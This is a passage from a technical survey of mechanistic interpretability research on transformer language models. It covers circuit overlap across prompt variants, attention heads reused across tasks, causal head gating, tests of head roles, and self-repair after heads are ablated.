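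Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within them. The gap was statistically reliable in every model. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structure might have concluded that the models treat rare and common words differently.

The exchange gave little support to that conclusion. Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. The remaining difference disappeared when the researchers used zero ablation. In all the models above 70 million parameters,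 connections shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

In a further test that did not depend on any circuit search, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with words in one band into a prompt with words in another. At the most effective layer, the four larger models gave the donor prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

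Makou and colleagues attribute one result that looks like specialisation to circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. When the researchers repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, circuits still transferred broadly between bands, but those for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

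A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a real one. To check whether their test would, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall an entry from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers and table recall depended on MLP blocks. The same search and exchange separated the rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.79, and circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their size alone. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

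This positive control makes the result for word frequency convincing, at least for effects of more than two or three percentage points, but it does not settle what happens between templates. Rare and common words produced a barely measurable difference in structure. The two groups of templates that Wu and colleagues found had almost nothing in common, which looks more like the two rules of the control, although the methods differ too much for a close comparison. Wu and colleagues also report one case in which a circuit taken from one prompt, where it was meant to encourage plural verbs, encouraged singular verbs when used on another.

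### Exchanging circuits between versions of a task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) applied the exchange test to changes that alter more than vocabulary. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the syntax (active or passive), the complexity (two people or three) or the domain (names or single letters). In the entity-binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each version, they kept the top 5% of the model's connections as that version's circuit. They then took pairs of versions and compared how well each version's circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour on the other version's prompts.

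| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

All nine pairs for sequence completion, a task close to the copying task of Makou and colleagues, worked in both directions. IOI had the highest share of complete failures, with at least one in each model. So the answer depends on the task and the change, and neither general claim about different circuits holds in every case.

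Most pairs fell in between. When only one circuit in a pair works on the other's prompts, it may contain everything the other needs and more, or the two may share part of a mechanism. Some gaps were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's behaviour on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

In the same data, the median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one and 0.45 for the seven pairs that worked in neither. Overlap was therefore somewhat lower when both directions failed, but it did not distinguish pairs that worked in both directions from pairs that worked in one.

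These counts only approximate the number of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but this would not cover the variation between repeated searches that Makou and colleagues measured. A circuit limited to 5% of the connections might also fail because it leaves out something that a larger one would include. A circuit can also pass when it should fail. The original IOI circuit gave better answers on DoubleIO than the full model did, so a test that looks only for a shortfall would pass it, even though its answers relied on S2 hacking. A sound test of a borrowed circuit has to check that it reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

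Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from their groups of IOI prompts are interchangeable. It is therefore unknown whether GPT-2 Small uses two mechanisms for the two name orders or one mechanism with reversed input.

### Grouping prompts before looking for a circuit

If the prompts for one task can involve several mechanisms, a circuit that does well on all the prompts may combine those mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition and entity-binding prompts in one dataset for Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. A researcher who saw only those last two scores could not have known that it combined two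 circuits that each did poorly on the other's task.

Their remedy is to group similar prompts first. They recorded which connections mattered most for each prompt, reduced these records to 20 dimensions and clustered them with a standard algorithm. They then looked for a separate circuit in each group. In a mixed set of IOI and sequence-completion prompts for GPT-2 Small, each of the seven groups contained prompts from only one task.

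Within a task, the method worked best on the seven pairs of versions whose circuits had failed in both directions. It put the two versions of all seven pairs into different groups, and for four pairs the resulting circuits clearly divided the versions between them. Random groups of prompts showed a division for two pairs. For the other pairs of versions in the task, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right, because the clusters and the circuits come from the same connection scores, so any errors in the scores would affect both.

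A head can therefore appear in a task's circuit because of its effect on only some of the prompts. Its average effect over the whole set would then understate its role on those prompts and overstate it on the rest.

### Counting heads by role

A list of heads is more stable than a list of connections, partly because it is less specific. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the shared core, rather than only those the search had selected, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. So although all 26 IOI heads recur on DoubleIO and TripleIO, what they exchange may still change considerably.

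Makou and colleagues also labelled the heads of their five Pythia models by whether they attend to the previous token, the start of the text or an earlier copy of the current token, or have diffuse attention. Between samples of different words, 77% to 87% of heads kept their label, and the labels were similar across frequency bands. However, two categories contain most of the heads, which raises the agreement expected by chance. In Pythia-1.4B, 67% of heads attended mainly to the start of the text and 27% were diffuse, so about half of the labels would agree by chance.

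The other 13% to 23% of heads changed label even though the task and prompt format stayed the same. Many may have been close to a cut-off, since halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels. Heads with the standard induction pattern appeared in the circuits more consistently. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 belonged to the core that every condition shared.

Labels based on attention patterns may also depend on the order of the prompt. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests four models on small logic problems. A problem states that A is true and B is false, defines C as a combination of the two, and asks for C. The facts come either before or after the definition. The paper uses attention patterns to identify splitting heads, which attend to the commas between parts of the problem;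 transmission heads, which gather information at the end of each part; and fact-retrieval heads, which attend back to the words "True" and "False".

The models processed facts, definition and question in the same sequence of layers under both orders. A single head may still look different, because a token can't attend to tokens that come after it. When the definition comes first, a head that normally retrieves facts from the definition's position can't do so, because the facts come later. Its attention pattern would change even if its weights were equally suited to retrieving facts.

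Ablation is a better test of whether the roles matter. Chen and colleagues removed the 64 highest-ranked heads for a role from Qwen3-8B and measured the model's accuracy.

| Heads removed | Facts first | Definition first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 92.8% |
| 64 splitting heads | 70.4% | 69.2% |
| 64 transmission heads | 62.6% | 60.0% |

In the Qwen3 models, removing heads without an assigned role did far less damage than removing heads with one. The labels were less informative in Mistral-7B, where removing heads without a role also lowered accuracy sharply, and in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing only eight heads of any role had nearly the full effect.

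In Qwen3-8B, heads that fit these descriptions matter to a similar degree under both prompt orders, but the group ablations do not establish that they are the same heads. To find out whether a given fact-retrieval head keeps its role, researchers would have to ablate that same head under both orders.

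## The same heads in different tasks

A head that moves names on IOI sentences might move colours or cities on other tasks. Its label would be too narrow, even though the head does the same thing in each task. The head might also do something unrelated on the other task, or be active without helping the model perform it. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by tracing circuits for two tasks in one model and examining what each head does in both.

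### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with the Colored Objects task. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Small did poorly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They first repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 Medium and found the same kinds of heads as Wang and colleagues. The model preferred the right name on every IOI prompt. On Colored Objects, it always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

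The researchers traced a circuit for each task by path patching backwards from the output. Together, the two circuits contained 32 different heads. Of these, 25 (78%) were in both, four were only in the IOI circuit and three were only in the Colored Objects circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

| Heads | On IOI | On Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads, such as L6H4 and L9H3 | detect the repeated name | detect the repeated object |
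| Mover heads, such as L15H14 and L16H15 | copy the remaining name | copy a colour |
| Inhibition heads L12H3, L13H4 and L13H13 | steer the movers away from the repeated name | active, but do not help |
| Negative mover L19H1 | lowers the score of the repeated name | attends mostly to the first token |
| Content gatherers L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15 | outside the circuit | tell the movers which object the question is about |

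On Colored Objects, the mover heads attended to colours instead of names and raised the score of whichever colour they attended to. They wrote the same kind of output as on IOI, but the size of their effects changed. L18H5 mattered much more on IOI, while L15H14 made the largest contribution on Colored Objects.

The researchers tested the content gatherers by blocking these heads' attention from the last token to the words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

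The inhibition heads are a less obvious case, because they were active on Colored Objects but were not part of its circuit. In IOI, the wrong name is the one that is repeated. Colored Objects has no similar cue for the wrong colours, and the heads spread their attention over all the listed colours and the answer to a solved example earlier in the prompt. Replacing their outputs with their outputs from other prompts improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%, so their original outputs were slightly harmful.

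Merullo and colleagues suspected that these heads could still perform the same function as in IOI if they attended to the right tokens. They forced the three inhibition heads to split their attention, at the last token, between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 81.5%. Doing the same to L19H1 alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, and combining the two interventions raised it to 93.7% without causing any new mistakes.

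The result for L19H1 is unsurprising, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because they work mainly through the movers. After the intervention, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct effect on the right answer roughly tripled. This is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to movers works for colours as well as names, but it doesn't show that the model uses the connection on this task, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong.

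### Shared heads and shared roles

The inhibition heads show that a head can leave a circuit but keep the ability it was labeled for. Comparisons in larger models show something similar for whole lists of heads. In GPT-2 XL, Merullo and colleagues found no overlap between the ten most important heads for IOI and the ten for Colored Objects. Yet when they examined the ten IOI heads on both tasks, they found shared roles that comparing the lists would have missed. Four heads acted as movers on both tasks, and one acted as a negative mover on both.

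*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar case in how models keep track of objects in boxes. A prompt can give a box's contents either by describing them or by stating an operation that puts something into the box. One group of heads shared few members across the circuits for these two kinds of prompt and acted at different positions in each. But patching this group's outputs from one kind of prompt into the other transferred the right objects more often than patching any other group, which suggests that different heads do the same job of linking objects to boxes.

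Conversely, a large overlap between circuits does not establish that the shared heads have a common role. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. With one search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The first method's circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, while the two methods' circuits for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23. Overlap can therefore depend more on the search method than on the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the components common to all tasks were mostly MLP blocks, and the few shared heads had general-purpose roles.

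A head that matters to two tasks may respond to different information in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that state which links exist between three points, A, B and C. Only the instruction changed. It asked either whether a path runs from A through B to C or whether A links directly to C.

The researchers slightly changed the output of an early head and measured the response in later ones. In the model Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same change had more than twice as much influence on one later head under the direct-link instruction (0.0238, compared with 0.0107). Its influence on another went from −0.0145 to almost zero.

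An experiment in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B used a simpler pair of tasks, reading the first fact or reading the second. Adding a vector to the model's early activations switched the task while the written instruction stayed the same. Two heads in later layers then responded mainly to the other fact. One could say that these heads changed roles, or that they always respond to the fact the task requires.

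The heads' effects on later components are harder to cover with one description. For each prompt, the researchers made small changes to one of these heads to estimate how the other responds, both with and without the added vector. They then tested the estimates on a separate intervention. In Gemma, the estimate for the current task had 53.6% less error than an average of the two estimates. In Qwen, the improvement was only 5.0%, so the evidence that downstream effects change is much stronger in Gemma than in Qwen.

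### Fitting a gate for every head

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that works on any dataset and needs no templates or guesses about what each head does. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate *G* between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts the gates to make the correct text more likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

This alone would leave a problem. A gate might end up near 1 because the head helps, or because the head makes no difference and nothing pushed its gate down. So the researchers add a small push to the quantity that the optimiser minimises:

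$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first sum covers prompts *x* with correct continuations *y*, and the second covers every head *h* in every layer *ℓ*. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate, so a positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. The researchers first fit the gates without a push, then use the result as the starting point for one fit in each direction, which gives two values for every head, $G^+$ and $G^-$. A facilitating head's gate stays near 1 in both fits, an interfering head's gate stays near 0 in both, and an irrelevant head's gate follows the push. The numbers below are made up.

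| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation: $G^-$ | Interference: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevance: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | **0.9** | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | **0.9** |

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using datasets of maths, syntax and commonsense questions. They repeated each fit with ten random seeds and assigned a head to a class if its score was at least 0.5. The ranges in the last two columns cover the four models.

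| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Commonsense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Maths | 39.0% | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

Maths depends on about twice as many heads as the other tasks. This may reflect the dataset more than arithmetic itself, because a worked solution also requires the model to understand English, reason in steps and format equations. For labels, the more important result is that few heads kept one class. On syntax, about 70% of heads were facilitating in at least one of the ten fits, but almost none were in all ten. Between 51% and 59% of heads were interfering in at least one fit. The two shares sum to more than 119% in every model, so at least 19% of heads received both labels, nearly always in different fits.

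The task, data and model weights were the same in every fit. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that can do the task, and that a head may help or interfere depending on which others are active. Variation between fits also makes it difficult to compare tasks. If a head is facilitating for maths in one fit and irrelevant for syntax in another, that is little evidence that its role differs between the tasks unless the difference is larger than those between fits on a single task.

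A second version of the method makes a more direct comparison. The researchers presented six simple tasks, such as forming plurals, with either ten worked examples or a written instruction and one example. They fitted one set of gates on five tasks to preserve performance in one format while destroying it in the other, then tested the gates on the sixth. When plurals were the test and the gates preserved the ten-example format, accuracy with ten examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to zero. When the gates preserved the instruction format instead, accuracy with ten examples fell to zero, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%. The model therefore seems to use partly separate heads to identify the task in each format, though how separate they are varies by task.

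### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Gates show whether a head matters but not what it does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often combine when they assign a head its role.

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages performance on the task.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read the task from the head's output.
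- **Same-prompt repair:** after the head has been removed, putting its original output back restores performance on that prompt.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** copying the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model carry out the original operation there.

Quirke tested heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. To find candidates for each task, he zeroed each head and scored it by the damage on that task's prompts minus the largest damage on any other kind of prompt. He then built sets of five heads for each task. In each model, no head appeared in the sets for more than one task. This is partly because the selection method gives a low score to any head that matters to several tasks.

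Classifiers could identify the kind of task from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well. The classifiers' accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected heads have a special role in these tasks.

The clearest example of the four-part test is Qwen answering clock questions, such as what time it is three hours before or after a given time. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which cut its probability to about 15% of the original. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats. Restoring the original output of the leading head, L0H0, at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at answer positions repaired only 6%. L0H0 therefore acts mainly while the model reads the question, which is when a head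 that selects addition or subtraction would have to act.

Quirke then copied L0H0's output from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, less than the corresponding rise of 1.338 in the control, where both prompts asked for the same operation. The scores of other candidate answers rose too, including ones in an impossible format. So the patch carried over general information about the source prompt, and the experiment is not evidence that L0H0 is an addition head.

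Another control uses two prompts that ask for different operations but have the same answer, to test whether the patch only makes a familiar answer more likely. A further control gives the prompt its own original activations, which should change nothing. Quirke also requires the patch to change which answer ranks first, because a small change in scores could have many causes.

None of the heads that acted mainly at prompt positions passed. The table shows how much of each head's damage Quirke could repair from prompt positions and how much a transfer changed the log-probability of the source prompt's answer.

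| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired | Change after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 95% | +0.126 |

In the last row, the source answer also gained 0.236 on the correct answer, but it gained 0.279 when both prompts asked for the same comparison.

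These results do not rule out a head that carries an operation from one prompt to another. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task. It is also unclear whether the test would detect such a head. Quirke checked its sensitivity in two other settings. The first used a function vector, an average activation from worked examples that can make a model perform the task they demonstrate. Adding one to an ambiguous prompt in Qwen raised success from 27% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation. The second setting was a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, an added vector overrode the requested operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs were inconclusive. Neither check tested an attention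 head in a large model whose prompt explicitly asked for a different operation, which is the case the table covers.

The transfer test also suits some labels better than others. A name mover's output contains the name it copied, but the copying operation is in the head's weights. Patching that output into another task would transfer the name and not the operation, so a name mover could fail the test while keeping its role. The test is more appropriate for a head whose output supposedly determines which operation the rest of the model performs.

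### Heads that help with several relations in translation

When a model translates "it" into German, it needs the gender of a noun that may be in an earlier sentence. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that help with such problems in four models translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. For each promising head, they set the head's attention from the ambiguous word to a useful word at 99% and checked whether the model preferred the right translation more often.

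Some heads helped with several relations between words, several languages and several kinds of ambiguity. One was L17H5 in EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual model. (The paper counts from one and calls this head 18-6.) In a test of German pronouns, the model was right 83.1% of the time. Forcing L17H5 to attend to the relevant noun in the German text raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. Training only the head's query and key weights so that it attended to that noun raised accuracy by 2.25 points, with little effect on general translation quality.

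Maka and colleagues call such heads "general-purpose". The label describes what the heads can contribute when someone directs their attention, as in the intervention on Colored Objects, not how often they attend to the useful word on their own. The researchers did not examine what the heads write.

By contrast, L13H8 in the same model already gives a lot of attention from the translated pronoun to the original one. The researchers set that attention to various values between 1% and 99% and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. They suspect that other heads supply the same information. A label based on where L13H8 attends would hold across several translation tasks, but it would not identify a head that those tasks depend on.

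### Retrieval heads in five languages

A retrieval head attends to a fact in a long text while the model repeats it. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) searched for these heads in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model about it. As the model wrote each word of the answer, they checked whether a head's strongest attention was on the same word in the hidden sentence. A head counted as a retrieval head if this happened for at least 1% of the sentence, on average.

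Of the heads that qualified in at least one language, 57.6% in Qwen2.5-7B qualified in all five, compared with 45.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5. Between 12% and 26% qualified in only one. Some of these may not be language-specific, because the cut-off was so low and there were only three hidden sentences. A head that scores 1.1% in German and 0.9% in Swahili would count as a retrieval head in German but not in Swahili.

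The researchers then put the hidden sentence in one language and asked for the answer in another. They looked for heads that attend to a word while the model writes its translation, and called them retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 retrieval heads and the top 15 retrieval-transition heads shared between zero and six heads, depending on the language. So a small change to the task, from repeating a fact to translating it, changed most of the top-ranked heads.

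In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the top 25 retrieval-transition heads lowered accuracy on English maths problems from 73.2% to 3.6%. Their name would not lead one to expect this, because the problems require no translation. Masking the top 25 retrieval heads lowered accuracy only to 56.0%. One explanation is that the retrieval-transition heads turn a language-neutral representation into words, even in English. Another is that masking them disrupts the model's ability to write.

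An analysis of Qwen2.5-7B's errors supports the second explanation at least in part. On German exam questions that the model got wrong under both kinds of masking, 13% of its answers were repetitive or incoherent when retrieval heads were masked, compared with 64% when retrieval-transition heads were masked. Heads can therefore matter greatly to a new task without performing the function their label describes.

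### Testing a label on a second task

Showing that a label holds on two tasks requires testing the same heads on both, and a new search on the second task may find different ones. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) avoided this problem in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* by choosing heads on one task and keeping the same heads for another. They chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using strings of symbols in which the proportion of two letters affected the model's preference for "yes" or "no". The second task gave the model 16 short reports, for example that an item is open or not closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other.

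Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating eight heads chosen on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2. The original heads therefore matter on both tasks. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the heads might weigh the evidence or merely help to produce the answer, and Li and colleagues could not tell which. In a wider scan of 1,024 combinations of symbol order and answer words, a fixed set of heads met the study's criteria for strong reuse in only 6%.

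A count of shared heads also needs a baseline. If two lists each contain *K* of a model's *N* heads, they will share an average of $K^2/N$ heads by chance. Two lists of 32 from a model with 1,024 heads would share one on average. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares sycophancy with lying, tests overlap against chance and against random lists that match the layers of the real ones. It requires a head to rank near the top on each task separately, using unrelated content, and then tests the heads by patching. The repeated fits by Nam and colleagues suggest another baseline, the overlap between two searches on the same task.

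The last requirement depends on the label. For a mover head, researchers should check on both tasks that it raises the score of whatever it attends to. For an inhibition head, they should change its output and see whether the movers attend elsewhere. A head that supposedly selects an operation should pass a transfer test with Quirke's controls. Ablation on both tasks cannot replace these checks, because removing a head could reduce performance by the same amount whether it has the same function in both tasks or a different one in each.

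## What other heads do when a labelled head is removed

Ablation is also an imperfect test of a head's role because the effect of removing a head depends on how the remaining heads respond. They may partly compensate for the missing head within the same forward pass, which researchers call self-repair. The ablated head then looks less important than it was, and researchers may label other heads for something they do mainly when part of the model is missing.

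The three name movers of GPT-2 Small are the standard example. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set their outputs to zero on IOI prompts. The logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, although the heads' direct effects had added up to 2.52.

| Heads | Direct effect before | Direct effect after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
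| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The eight backup heads supplied about half of the compensation. The other half came from heads without that label, including the two negative name movers.

Ablating the backup heads alone also had little effect, lowering the logit difference by 0.30. But ablating both groups together lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the eleven heads' individual effects (0.67). About half of the original logit difference still remained, so the model does not rely only on these eleven heads to favour the right name.

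### Early accounts of self-repair

A year after Wang and colleagues described the backup heads, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and reported similar compensation on prompts about facts. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found that MLP layers partly erase what earlier layers write, which turned out to matter for self-repair.

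McDougall and colleagues worked out how much of the repair on IOI prompts comes from copy suppression. For each head *c* after the name movers, they compared its direct effect before the ablation, $x_c$, with its direct effect afterwards, $y_c$. The head's share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The shares of the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, add up to 39%. These two heads have less to suppress after the ablation, but they do nothing new in response to it.

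When name movers are removed, backup heads compensate by attending more to the right name and copying it more. To see why, McDougall and colleagues combined the OV circuit of a name mover with the QK circuits of later heads. In the combined weights, a name mover's output reduces how much backup heads attend to the copied name and increases how much negative heads attend to it. Removing the name movers therefore lifts a limit on how much the backup heads copy.

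It is less clear which part of the name movers' output has this effect. Removing the component that directly raises the right name's logit changed most backup heads very little, so those heads must respond mainly to another part of the output, which the researchers did not identify.

### Self-repair on general text

The IOI task and the prompts about facts are narrow. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on general text, including a million tokens of the Pile for Pythia-1B. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, and measured

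$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2 when the head is removed, the self-repair is 0.3.

Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. According to Rushing and Nanda, previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be subject to self-repair, though they call this observation anecdotal.

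Part of the repair requires no response from any other head. Just before the output, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The divisor falls to *S′*, and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

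Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it lowers the final LayerNorm's divisor from $S$ to $S'$, with $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit becomes $(15 - 0.5) \times 1.02 = 14.79$, so it falls by only 0.21. The rescaling has offset more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which they treat as a rough figure. How often the divisor falls depends on the type of ablation. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most, it fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation and in every case under zero ablation.

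Individual neurons in later MLP layers account for another part of the compensation. If a head raises a token's logit by 1.0 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most for removing L30H8 often made up for a tenth or more of the head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated most varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

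These mechanisms also suggest why repair is incomplete. A neuron can remove only as much suppression as it was applying, and the effect of rescaling depends on the length of the residual stream, which has little to do with what the removed head did. There is no reason to expect either effect to match the size of the loss. Many other neurons also change slightly in both directions, which adds noise. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation and suspected that some of it is a side effect of removing the head, which puts the model into a state that no real text would produce.

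### Finding backups by ablating each head twice

Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is a systematic way to find backup heads. It ablates every candidate head *u* once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads *S*, such as the three name movers. The score is the growth in the effect of ablating *u*:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

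Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set *M*, and $z_\varnothing$ is the vector for the intact model. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary as the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. If a head's effect grows from 0.02 to 0.10 after the name movers are ablated, its score is 0.08. Even an important head scores zero if its effect is 0.10 in both cases.

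The second ablation is necessary because a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model. To prove this, Gong and colleagues constructed a simple case. Let *q* be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are not. A backup head has activation $a_b$, an irrelevant head has activation $a_n$, and both activations are 1 unless someone ablates the head. The model adds the following to its logits, where *w* is a vector that favours the right name:

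$$\left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right] w$$

With the name movers present, *q* is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so ablating the backup head or slightly changing its activation has no effect. The same is true of the irrelevant head, which does not appear in the formula. The two heads therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, and any score based only on these measurements must be equal for both. Once the name movers are removed, the bracket equals $a_b$, and the entire signal comes from the backup head.

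On real IOI prompts, the researchers ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 Small other than the name movers and measured how well the ranking picked out the eight known backups. Their measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method of estimating a head's importance in the intact model. The ranking depends on which heads are removed, since the score fell to about 0.40 when the researchers removed other sets of three heads with a similar effect on the output and at a similar depth.

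L10H6 is a typical case. In the intact model, it gives 0.29 of its attention to the right name but has a direct effect of only +0.07. Without the name movers, its direct effect rises to +0.21.

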